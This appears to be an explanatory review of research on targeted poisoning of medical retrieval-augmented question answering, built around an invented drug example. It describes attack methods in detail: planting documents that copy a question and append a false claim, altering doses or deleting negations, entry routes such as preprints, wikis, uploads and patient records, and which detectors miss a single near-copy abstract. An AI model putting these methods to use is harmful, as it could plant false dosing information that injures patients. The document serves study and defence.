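# Targeted poisoning of medical and clinical retrieval-augmented question answering

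## How medical question answering with retrieval works, and why it is a target

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system searches a document collection, called the corpus, and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Medical RAG systems search research abstracts, treatment guidelines, drug labels or patient records. The method lets a model use and cite documents that are newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on the corpus. In targeted poisoning, an attacker exploits that dependence by planting false documents in the corpus so that chosen questions get a chosen wrong answer, while answers to other questions stay the same.

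An attacker can poison the documents a system retrieves without changing the model itself. Training-time poisoning instead puts false text into the model's training data. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions to the model in a document, whereas a poisoned medical abstract may be ordinary apart from a wrong dose.

### One question about a dose

Suppose a hospital doctor asks for the highest daily dose of velmorax for a patient with severe kidney disease. Velmorax is a blood thinner invented for this example, and its label sets that limit at 4 mg.

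Before receiving any questions, the system cuts every document in the corpus into passages, because a forty-page drug label covers too many subjects to match well with a single question. Engineers choose the passage size. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tried passages of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They let neighbouring passages overlap by 64 or 100 tokens, so that a sentence near a cut is more likely to appear whole in at least one of them. Cutting up a drug label can put a dose in one passage and the words that restrict it to patients with healthy kidneys in the passage before.

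The system then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The doctor's question gets an embedding too. A component called the retriever scores each passage T against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), f(T))

The function f produces the embeddings, and sim measures how close two embeddings are, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, and experiments often use k = 5. Many working systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates.

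For velmorax, the top five passages might be the label's passage on kidney disease (score 0.84), its general dosing passage (0.81), two trial abstracts (0.77 and 0.74) and a review of blood thinners (0.70). The system puts these passages and the question into one prompt and tells the model to answer from the passages. The model writes "4 mg" and cites the label.

An attacker then plants one document in the corpus, written like a pharmacology abstract, that gives a dose of 40 mg for exactly these patients. If it scores 0.88, it ranks first and the review drops out of the retrieved set. The model then has two passages that answer the question, and their doses differ by a factor of ten.

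### Retrieved, then believed

For the planted abstract to work, the retriever has to return it and the model has to adopt its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and most later attacks start from them. Meeting one can make it harder to meet the other, because a text that only repeats the question will rank near the top but contains no claim for the model to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the retriever.

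They took 100 questions from each of three general question sets and planted five such texts per question, in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen words. This test is crude, but when the researchers read the answers themselves, the figures changed only slightly (for GPT-4 on the first set, from 97% to 92%).

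Their comparison with simpler attacks on that first set, Natural Questions, shows why both conditions are necessary:

| What the planted texts contained | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to rank highly | 99% | 1% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false claim | 96% | 97% |

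In the last row, the attackers planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model usually read almost nothing else. "Believed" is a strong word for repeating the only account it was given. The velmorax case is a harder test because it sets one false passage against one true one.

Work from 2026 partly meets that harder test, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single document per question and got the false answer in 61% to 91% of cases, but they used small models and corpora of about 115 to 9,100 genuine passages. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that splitting documents into passages and reranking them cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 84–93% to 12–17%, but an attack they redesigned for such systems still reached 89–96%. Results also depend on scoring. When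 Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question in *Prevented is Not Protected*, 60 of 100 answers contained the false target, but a language model acting as judge classed only 35 as endorsing it. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so they don't show how well the newest models resist.

### Where false text can enter, and who might put it there

The attack needs write access to something that the system will later index, and medicine has many such places.

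Preprint servers, which post manuscripts before peer review, are among the easiest places to plant false medical papers. Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, uploaded two bogus papers about an eye condition that does not exist. Several large chatbots then described the condition as real. Journals have reviewers who may catch a false paper, but one that gets past them carries more authority. Ordinary web pages need no review. For systems that draw on the open web, Zou and colleagues point to fake news sites and Wikipedia edits as ways in, and cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

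False content can also enter from inside the clinic. A doctor may upload a PDF, such as a manufacturer's leaflet, and ask the system to answer from it. A hospital may index its own protocols, which an employee with editing rights can change. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds two more routes, databases of linked facts and a chat system's stored memory, and notes that planted content can persist between sessions. A false file may therefore affect people other than the person who uploaded it.

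Unlike errors in general medical sources, a false statement in a patient record concerns one person, so it can't be checked against a textbook. Patient records also contain a growing amount of machine-written text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in early 2026, 30% of US physicians surveyed said they use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% said they use it to summarise charts. An error in a summary can end up in a note, and the next search of the record may retrieve it.

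Zou and colleagues mention attackers who want to bias product recommendations, spread false financial news about a company or promote health misinformation. In medicine, a seller might want a supplement to appear among the treatments for a disease. A competitor might want velmorax to look dangerous, as might an investor who has bet against its maker. A campaigner against a vaccine might sincerely believe the false passage. An insider might act out of a grudge or with a particular patient in mind.

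Advertising prices suggest a commercial motive for poisoning. OpenEvidence is a free AI search engine for clinicians that earns money from advertising. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, an investment-research report, estimates that drug and device makers pay $70 to more than $150 per thousand times an advertisement is shown to a physician. A passage that biases the answer could be worth more to a dishonest seller than an advertisement beside it. This is an inference about incentives, not evidence that any company has tried it.

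### Why medicine is a high-stakes target

In the general experiments, a successful attack usually produces a wrong name, such as the wrong actor in a film. In medicine, a much smaller edit can injure someone. Moving a decimal point changes 4 mg of velmorax to 40 mg, and deleting "not" turns a warning into a recommendation. The altered passage keeps nearly all the words of the genuine one, so its embedding should be close to the original's and it should rank about as well. Medical questions also tend to follow predictable wording, which makes it easier to write a passage that matches them.

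Poisoning attacks succeeded less often when the corpus contained more correct text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. In their set-up and by their scoring, its success rate fell from 62% to 11% when they added a moderate number of correct texts, and to 3% when they added a large number, because the correct texts displaced the planted ones from the top results. A stronger attack, which presents the true answer as out of date, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Similarly, when Pereira and colleagues gave the system a second, clean copy of the collection, planted documents dropped by about 1.7 places in the ranking on average.

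Both experiments used general questions, so applying their results to drugs is an analogy, though a fairly direct one. A drug that doctors have prescribed for fifty years appears in thousands of abstracts, and a false dose must compete with all of them. Velmorax, licensed three months ago, has only a label and two trials. For a rare disease, the relevant literature may be a handful of case reports, and one planted document could make up a large part of what the retriever finds. New drugs and rare diseases are also the subjects people most need to look up.

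Many people who ask AI about their health cannot check the answer. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments. Of those who had asked about their physical health, only 58% said they later followed up with a doctor. A further KFF poll found that by May, 29% of adults were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before, and 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people worldwide who bring health-care questions to ChatGPT each day (*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026). These figures cover all AI use, and chatbots often answer from training alone without searching, so the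 figures give an upper limit on the number of people a poisoned corpus could reach this way.

Clinicians' use of AI is more closely linked to retrieval. In the AMA survey, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. OpenEvidence claimed in January 2026 that more than 40% of US physicians use its search engine daily. That figure looks high compared with the AMA's 39% for research summaries from any tool, unless many physicians do not count a quick search as part of their practice.

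Better evidence came in October, when Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis of OpenEvidence's records in the medical journal JAMA. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that they counted 952,008 verified US clinicians, who had sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use but did not check whether the answers were right.

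It found that a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, where a false number can harm a patient, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Clinicians also often asked about specialties other than their own. These questions made up 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share and 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. A cardiologist would probably question a 40 mg dose of a blood thinner whose usual dose is 4 mg, but might miss a similar error for a skin drug. Published tests of these systems offer limited reassurance. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), from the medical-AI site iamedicale.org, most of them cover diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, which leaves accuracy on treatments and doses largely unknown.

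## Getting false documents retrieved: the test of 225 medical search set-ups

A planted document can change an answer only if it ranks high enough for the retriever to pass it to the model. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, measured how often this happens in medical collections. They tried one simple attack on 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and planted content. On average across the combinations, the planted document ranked first or second in about 84% of attempts, with a range of 58% to 100%. They presented a revised version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

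The attack takes little skill, because each planted document is just the question, copied word for word, followed by the attacker's text. PoisonedRAG joins the two parts in the same way, but its added text always supports a false answer. Xian and colleagues tested whether a retriever would return almost any text attached to a question, so most of their additions had nothing to do with medicine.

### What counted as a success

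The smallest of the three corpora held 18 medical textbooks, cut into about 126,000 passages. StatPearls, a peer-reviewed reference work for clinicians, supplied 301,000 passages. For PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts, the researchers took a random 2 million of some 24 million entries because they lacked the computing power to process the rest.

All three retrievers compare embeddings. Contriever is a general-purpose model, SPECTER specialises in scientific papers, and MedCPT in biomedicine. MedCPT's developers trained it on about 255 million records of which article a person clicked after a PubMed search. The medical RAG system in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable* (2026) still uses it to search 26 million passages.

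The 7,663 questions came from three sets of medical exam questions (MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA) and two sets about research findings (PubMedQA and BioASQ). MedQA questions, which describe a patient in detail, average 177 tokens, while BioASQ questions average 17.

The researchers planted five kinds of content: invented personal details, invented diagnostic information, and false answers to trivia from each of three general question sets. They wrote three texts of each kind and averaged the results. An attempt counted as a success if the planted document ranked in the top two for its question. Counting only first place lowered the success rates by at most about four percentage points.

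The success rates in this study measure retrieval, not wrong answers, because no language model answered any questions. A student's made-up email address can rank second for a question about chest pain without changing the treatment a model recommends. The question-only texts in the PoisonedRAG comparison likewise ranked at the top and almost never changed an answer. For a system that passes two documents to its model, the 84% is at best an upper limit on how often this attack could work.

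### Why the added text barely lowers the score

Write q for the question, p for the added text and q+p for the two joined together. As before, f turns a text into its embedding. Adding p moves the embedding by some amount v, so that f(q+p) = f(q) + v. If the retriever scores by dot product, the planted document gets

f(q)·f(q+p) = f(q)·f(q) + f(q)·v

When v is perpendicular to f(q), the last term is zero, and the planted document scores as high as an exact copy of the question would. Xian and colleagues call this property *orthogonal augmentation*. They say it holds when the embedding of p is nearly perpendicular to that of q.

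In a two-dimensional example, the question about the highest dose of velmorax is at (2, 0), and the added text moves the planted document to (2, 1.5). The document's score is 2×2 + 0×1.5 = 4, the same as the question's score against itself. A genuine passage from the label, at (0.7, 2), answers the question better but scores only 1.4.

The researchers checked the property on MedQA questions with three sets of added texts. For Contriever, a question scored 2.95 against itself on average, and the addition changed that by 0.05 to 0.13, which is less than 5%. For MedCPT the self-score was 88.8 and the change 0.42 to 1.64, less than 2%. The angle between the shift and the question was 93 to 99 degrees. (Angles above 90 degrees should lower the score slightly, so the positive changes are probably sizes without their sign.)

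The property may hold even when the embeddings are not close to perpendicular, as the explanation assumes they are. With MedCPT, the added texts scored between 62.5 and 84.4 against the question. If all these embeddings have about the same length, the angles between the added texts and the question were roughly 18 to 45 degrees, yet the score hardly changed. This makes the velmorax case more worrying, because a false statement about velmorax's dose would lie close to a question about that dose.

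A high score helps the attacker only if genuine documents score lower, and they do. For MMLU-Med questions and the textbook corpus, the five nearest genuine passages scored an average of 0.98 with Contriever, compared with 3.49 when the question was scored against itself. With MedCPT, the averages were 66.2 and 125. The angle between question and passage was about 71 degrees with Contriever and 48 degrees with MedCPT. A textbook passage that answers a question rarely resembles the question closely, so a planted document has plenty of room to score higher.

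Many systems use the cosine of the angle instead of the dot product, so even a perpendicular shift lowers the planted document's score, because it widens the angle. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.8. The planted document can still outrank genuine passages at 71 degrees with a shift up to 2.9 times as long as the question's embedding, but only up to 1.1 times as long if those passages are at 48 degrees. Cosine scoring therefore restricts an attacker more than the dot product does, but still allows large shifts.

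However, the theory can't be the whole explanation. On BioASQ questions, genuine textbook passages scored 1.02 on average with Contriever, while the self-score was 4.4. If every shift were perpendicular, the planted document would be retrieved nearly every time, but it was retrieved in only about 62% of attempts. Question length probably matters. Contriever embeds a text by averaging over its tokens, and when 40 tokens are added to a 17-token question, the question makes up only 30% of the text. As a crude estimate, the planted document then keeps 30% of the self-score, about 1.3, which is close to what genuine passages score. When 40 tokens are added to a 177-token MedQA question, the question still makes up more than 80% of the text. The researchers checked orthogonal augmentation only on MedQA, where it was most likely to hold.

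MedCPT uses one encoder for questions and another for articles. The derivation uses a single encoder, f, for both, so it applies to MedCPT only to the extent that the two encoders agree.

### Biomedical training gave no reliable protection

One might expect a retriever trained on medicine to rank real medical text above a question with a stranger's phone number attached. The results for the textbook corpus don't bear that out. Each figure here is the average over the five kinds of planted content:

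| Question set | Average length in tokens | Contriever (general) | SPECTER (scientific) | MedCPT (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 65% | 85% | 82% |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| BioASQ | 17 | 62% | 97% | 95% |

MedCPT returned the planted document more often than Contriever on BioASQ, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, whichever kind of content the researchers added. It did so slightly less often on MedQA. The two were level on MMLU-Med, although with StatPearls MedCPT's rate was lower, at 73% against Contriever's 81%. These results don't justify choosing MedCPT for resistance to poisoning.

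The gap between genuine passages and the question doesn't predict this ranking either. It is proportionally larger for Contriever, which should make Contriever the easier target. People who search PubMed may often click on articles whose titles repeat their search words, and training on those clicks could teach a retriever to rank a document higher when it opens with the question.

Xian and colleagues attribute the high rates on PubMedQA to its long questions, but by their own count those questions average 24 tokens, among the shortest of the five sets. Question length partly explains Contriever's results on the other four sets, but it explains very little about MedCPT and SPECTER, which did about as badly on the shortest questions as on the longest.

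*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports attacks on several newer retrievers, which are built on large language models. Success rates also differed substantially between these retrievers and between datasets, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one combination of retriever and dataset applies to its own.

The choice of corpus made less difference than the choice of retriever. The average over all questions fell from 78% with the textbooks to 76% with StatPearls for Contriever, from 92% to 88% for SPECTER and from 91% to 85% for MedCPT. StatPearls has more than twice as many passages to compete with the planted one, which could account for the drop. Both collections consist of reviewed material, but neither gave clear protection. This is because the score depends on a passage's words, not on who reviewed it, so review can only help before a document enters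 the corpus.

The PubMed figures deserve less trust. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 success rates match the StatPearls ones to two decimal places, although the PubMed sample is nearly seven times larger and contains different text. For SPECTER, only 5 of 25 match. So many matches suggest an error in the table, which shouldn't be taken as evidence that corpus size doesn't matter. The sample also left out eleven in every twelve abstracts, some of which might have outranked the planted documents.

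### Guessing what doctors will ask

The attack as described needs the exact question, which an attacker would not normally have. Xian and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 reword the questions while the planted documents kept the original wording. They did this for the textbook corpus and three question sets. On MedQA, success rates still averaged above 90% for every retriever. On MMLU-Med they fell further, from 82% to 65% for MedCPT, from 86% to 73% for SPECTER and from 82% to 70% for Contriever. The lowest rate was 52%, for MedCPT with one kind of trivia.

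Xian and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which is accurate for MedQA but understates the drop on MMLU-Med. The test also left out BioASQ and MedMCQA, whose short questions have fewer words that can change without affecting retrieval. Oddly, Contriever's average on PubMedQA rose from 82% to 97% after rewording.

To show that medical questions are easy to guess, the researchers also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and repeated the attack with Contriever on PubMed. About 92% of attempts succeeded. However, they built the planted documents from the same 100 questions, so the test shows that the attack works on plausible questions but doesn't measure how often an attacker's guess would match what a doctor types.

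*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on attackers who know only part of a query. The study used two public test collections, SciFact, made up of scientific claims, many of them biomedical, and NFCorpus, which covers health and nutrition. For 162 long SciFact queries, the attacker was given only a few of the query's significant words, picked at random. With two words, about a fifth of the total, at least one of five planted documents reached the top ten for 40% of queries. With four words, this rose to 90%. Someone targeting a new drug already knows its name and can easily guess other likely words, such as "dose", "maximum" and "kidney".

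*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks on systems that search medical images together with text. The attacks are designed to work even if the attacker doesn't know the question.

### Detecting planted documents by distance

Xian and colleagues based a defence on the same geometry. Genuine documents tend to lie at a wide angle from the question and a planted one lies close to it, so the planted document should look out of place among genuine documents. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where genuine documents vary little. Ordinary distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike, so it misses the difference.

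The defender starts with an anchor set, a collection of documents known to be genuine and related to the questions that need protection. For a new document with embedding x, the detector computes

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding of the anchor set and Σ describes how the anchor embeddings spread around it. MedCPT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and with a modest anchor set the raw estimate of the spread, S, is too unstable to invert. The researchers therefore blend it with a uniform spread:

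Σ = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I

Here d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the total variance, I is the identity matrix and β is a number between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the calculation more stable but discards more information from the anchor set. Detection fell from 99% at β = 0.001 to 95–98% at β = 0.2.

The Mahalanobis detector flags a document if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchor set's scores. With MedCPT and SPECTER, it caught over 98% of the planted documents, while a simpler check on the length of the embedding caught fewer than half. With Contriever, the simpler check did about as well as the detector, because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings. The detector also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's documents.

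These rates are impressive, but the detector also flags genuine documents. The threshold is set so that 5% of the anchor documents score above it. If other genuine documents resemble the anchor set, the detector will flag 5% of them too. For 2 million abstracts, that means about 100,000 false alarms that someone has to review or discard.

A common disease has plenty of trustworthy documents for the anchor set, but a new drug such as velmorax has far too few to estimate a spread in 768 dimensions. The defender could add documents about other blood thinners, but might then flag a genuine velmorax abstract because it reports something new.

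More seriously, the test documents were easy to tell apart from medical text, since each contained a whole question and most ended in something irrelevant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that spam filters can also catch appended questions. But a copy of a genuine abstract with 4 mg changed to 40 mg would have almost the same embedding as the original. Closeness to genuine documents also seems to help an attack. In experiments for *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), planted documents far from the genuine ones were less effective than those nearby. This detector may therefore be most likely to miss the most harmful planted documents.

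Later detectors look for similarity between planted documents. In tests of one such detector, *GuardRAG* (2026), documents planted for the same question were closer to one another than to genuine documents in 896 of 900 cases. This helps catch attackers who plant several documents at a time. *CleanBase* (2026), which also relies on this similarity, points out that an attacker could plant fewer documents or make them less alike. A single false abstract about velmorax would escape this kind of check because there would be no other planted document to compare it with.

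### Keyword search and reranking

All three retrievers in the 225 combinations used only embeddings. Many working systems also run a keyword search, usually with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A hybrid search merges the two rankings.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested hybrid search as a defence on about 68,000 posts from a computer-security forum. The attack used pairs of documents. An algorithm swapped words in them to bring their embeddings closer to the target question. Both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts with embedding search, and in none with hybrid search. When Thornton optimised the documents for keywords too, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts, on a smaller sample of posts.

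Hybrid search protects much less against false documents that contain the question itself, because they match on keywords as well as meaning. Sung and colleagues found that one such document per query reached the top ten of a hybrid search for every SciFact query and 89% of NFCorpus queries. With five per query, about 55% of SciFact queries still had a relevant genuine document in the top ten, down from 66% before the attack. In those cases, a model would receive genuine evidence alongside the false documents.

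Sung and colleagues also tried a filter that rejects any document repeating nearly all of a question's significant words. It removed every planted document that contained the full question. The filter did little harm to ordinary searches on SciFact, but it halved their measured quality on NFCorpus, where queries have only two or three significant words on average and a good answer naturally contains them all. When the planted documents repeated only four words of the question, 78% of the SciFact attacks got past the filter. A reranker that favours varied results did not change how many queries returned a planted document.

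Rerankers that judge relevance are more promising, but their protection is limited. In tests by Nie and colleagues, reranking combined with splitting documents stopped most PoisonedRAG attacks, but not the team's redesigned version. Splitting provided part of the protection. When a typical PoisonedRAG document was cut into 128-character pieces, the piece most similar to the question kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity. Medical systems often use longer passages. The 26-million-passage index mentioned above cuts its text at 256 tokens, so most of Xian and colleagues' planted documents would probably fit whole into one passage. The reranker is the larger obstacle because it ranks passages higher when they answer the question by themselves. When Nie and colleagues stopped optimising their redesigned documents for the reranker, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to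 56%.

A fluent false article answers the question by itself, and a ranking model trained to judge relevance won't necessarily rank a true article above it. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) had language models write harmful articles on health topics and tested them on four neural ranking models, the kind that rerankers use. Articles written with examples of misinformation on other topics as a guide outranked helpful ones about 90% of the time.

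Reranking can also take the source into account. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a health corpus of 120 documents, 10 of them false, the false share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The false documents were accurately labelled, for example as "AI-generated", and were harder to suppress when the labels were forged. A false paper published in a real journal would get the highest weight even with an accurate label.

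## What a false document does to a health answer: the TREC misinformation tests

A model may not adopt a false article's claim even when the article reaches the top of the search results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues tested how often models do. They skipped the search and gave documents directly to six language models, along with questions about whether a treatment works. With no document, GPT-4.1's answers on general treatments matched the medical consensus 88.9% of the time. The rate rose to 98.2% with one helpful document and fell to 37.7% with one harmful document instead.

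### The questions and the documents

The questions come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-engine tests run by the US standards institute NIST. For several years TREC included a health misinformation track, in which teams built systems to rank correct health information above incorrect.

The 2020 questions all have the form "Can X Y COVID-19?", where X is a treatment and Y is a word such as "prevent" or "worsen". The documents are news articles from January to April of that year. Under the guidelines from TREC (2020), each answer is based on the medical consensus when the organisers wrote the question, and participants must accept it even if later evidence contradicts it. A model that uses later evidence could therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

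The 2021 questions cover general treatments, such as putting ice on a burn, and the documents are ordinary web pages. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* that human assessors judged whether each page was useful, whether it supported the treatment and how credible it was. The organisers then compared each page's position with the accepted answer. The harmful pages that Amirshahi and colleagues chose from this set were all incorrect but had good or excellent credibility, so they are a fair stand-in for carefully planted documents.

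The researchers kept only questions with at least one helpful and one harmful document, which left 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general treatments. They used up to ten documents of each kind per question, 422 helpful and 296 harmful in all.

They added six kinds of machine-written false document from Bigdeli and colleagues, whose articles often outranked genuine ones in the ranking tests described earlier:

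- Rewriter and Paraphraser documents are reworded versions of existing harmful documents.
- Fact-Inversion documents are helpful documents with their claims reversed.
- FSAP documents are new articles that a model wrote after seeing examples of harmful ones. The examples concern the same question in one version (IntraQ) and other questions in the other (InterQ).
- Liar documents are articles that a model wrote from the question and the wrong answer alone.

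Each question also came in three forms. Suppose velmorax prevents strokes. The neutral form asks whether it does. The consistent form assumes the right answer, with the user saying a doctor told them this and asking how the drug works. In the inconsistent form, the user has heard the claim but doesn't believe it. For a treatment that doesn't work, the researchers swapped the consistent and inconsistent templates.

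Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then classified each answer's position. A second model mostly agreed with it, with a kappa of 0.90 on the COVID-19 set and 0.82 on the general set (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An answer counted as correct only if its position matched the accepted one, so an answer that took no side counted as wrong. The 62.3% of GPT-4.1's answers counted as wrong in the harmful-document test therefore can't be read as an attack success rate.

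### One document at a time

The table gives the share of correct answers to neutral questions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Document given | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (74–100) | 82% (67–96) | 86% (73–100) | 86% (73–100) |
| Helpful | 98% (97–100) | 99% (97–100) | 95% (92–98) | 95% (91–98) |
| Harmful | 38% (31–45) | 43% (36–51) | 70% (62–79) | 80% (73–87) |
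| Rewriter | 61% (55–67) | 56% (49–62) | 86% (81–91) | 91% (87–94) |
| Paraphraser | 63% (57–69) | 58% (51–64) | 83% (78–89) | 86% (80–90) |
| Fact-Inversion | 35% (28–41) | 37% (31–43) | 79% (73–85) | 83% (77–88) |
| FSAP-InterQ | 21% (16–26) | 25% (20–31) | 60% (53–66) | 74% (67–80) |
| FSAP-IntraQ | 6% (3–9) | 7% (4–10) | 40% (33–47) | 59% (52–66) |
| Liar | 4% (2–7) | 3% (1–5) | 19% (14–25) | 31% (25–38) |

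GPT-5 scored 81.6% on general questions with no document, 98.7% with a helpful document and 43.4% with a harmful one.

With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 24 of 27 questions correctly (89%). The interval for that score overlaps the one for helpful documents, so the gain from a helpful document could be chance. The drop with a harmful document is far too large to be chance. The intervals in the document rows are probably too narrow. For the general questions with harmful documents, they are about as wide as they would be for 175 independent answers, but those 175 documents belong to only 27 questions. A model that is easily misled about one treatment will probably be misled by several documents about it.

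The reworded documents did less damage than the human-written harmful ones, perhaps because the models that reworded them softened some of the false claims. The Liar documents, which were written from scratch, did the most damage. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a Liar document is more fluent and confident because it isn't tied to an existing text. It also addresses exactly the question asked, which a web page may do only in passing. With a Liar document, none of the six models got more than 4.4% of the neutral general questions right. The smallest, LLaMA-3 8B, scored 0.4%.

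Both GPT models were much harder to mislead about COVID-19. For GPT-5, a harmful news article made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that developers trained their models with special care on pandemic misinformation. With no document, GPT-4.1 did about equally well on the two question sets, so the gap isn't simply due to the models having learned more of the COVID-19 answers. The gap also appears with Liar documents, which were based on neither news articles nor web pages, so differences between those two sources can't fully explain it. If wide discussion of a subject during training protects a model, the model would have almost no protection against false documents about a new drug such as velmorax.

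### Genuine evidence as a counterweight

Testing a model with only a single false document is artificial, because a medical search would usually return some genuine text as well. GPT-4.1 therefore received one helpful and one false document together, in both orders, with up to ten pairs per question.

For general questions in the consistent form, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% correctly with no documents and 1.7% with only a Liar document. Adding a helpful document to the Liar document raised accuracy to 39% when the helpful one came first and 45% when it came second. Both results are still far below GPT-4.1's accuracy with no documents, so Amirshahi and colleagues' conclusion that helpful evidence can preserve robustness is generous for this case.

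The researchers also conclude that document order hardly matters, and most of the intervals overlap. But in the three comparisons with figures in the text, GPT-4.1 did six to eight points better when the helpful document came second. If this small effect is real, a planted document has slightly less influence when it ranks first.

In another experiment, they cut all the documents into overlapping 512-word passages and used a reranker to pick the best ten for each question. More than nine in ten of the chosen passages came from machine-written false documents. GPT-4.1 then answered 13% of the neutral general questions correctly and 25% of the COVID-19 ones. The researchers present this as conventional retrieval, but their collection contained six machine-written false documents for every helpful one, and nearly four in five of all its documents were machine-written fakes before reranking.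 An attacker who plants one or a few documents in PubMed would control a far smaller share of the collection.

The last experiment used ten passages, split eight to two. With eight helpful passages followed by two false ones, GPT-4.1 often got every question right. With eight Liar passages followed by two helpful ones, it got 4% of the general questions and 25% of the COVID-19 questions right even in the consistent form, and none of the general questions right in the inconsistent form. The percentages reported for these ten-passage experiments fit 23 general and 16 COVID-19 questions, fewer than the full sets, so one answer changes a result by four to six points.

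GPT-4.1's answers mostly matched whichever position had more text supporting it. The larger group of passages always came first, so the experiment can't fully separate quantity from order, but the paired test suggests that order has the smaller effect. Correct text may therefore protect an answer both by pushing planted documents out of the top results, as Zhang and colleagues found, and by outweighing the false passages that remain, as it did here.

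This second kind of protection is weaker than it looks for velmorax. Four of the five retrieved passages are genuine, but only one of those four answers the doctor's question.

### When the question assumes the wrong answer

With no document, GPT-4.1 got 92.5% of general questions right in the consistent form but only 66.7% in the inconsistent form. A helpful document raised the inconsistent score to 93.0%, so good evidence almost cancelled the effect of the user's mistake. A harmful document and a mistaken user together lowered accuracy more than either alone, to 32.6% for GPT-4.1 and 22.9% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. With a Liar document, the form of a general question made little difference to most models because they got nearly every question wrong either way.

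Amirshahi and colleagues report that every model scored highest on consistent questions and lowest on inconsistent ones, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, given helpful COVID-19 documents, GPT-5 scored 86.0% on consistent questions and 95.8% on inconsistent ones. Wording may partly explain the differences in scores, because the question templates differ in more than the assumption. One cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other cites hearsay and asks for confirmation. A model might favor the doctor's claim or respond to the request for an explanation by giving one.

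A mistaken question can also change which documents the retriever finds, but this effect is absent when researchers choose the documents themselves. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. The closest matches may well be pages that promote it. They trained a reranker to prefer documents that keep a model's answer correct even when the question contains a false belief. If no document scores high enough, the system declines to answer. They report better results than standard retrievers and rerankers, but they built their biased test from general-knowledge questions.

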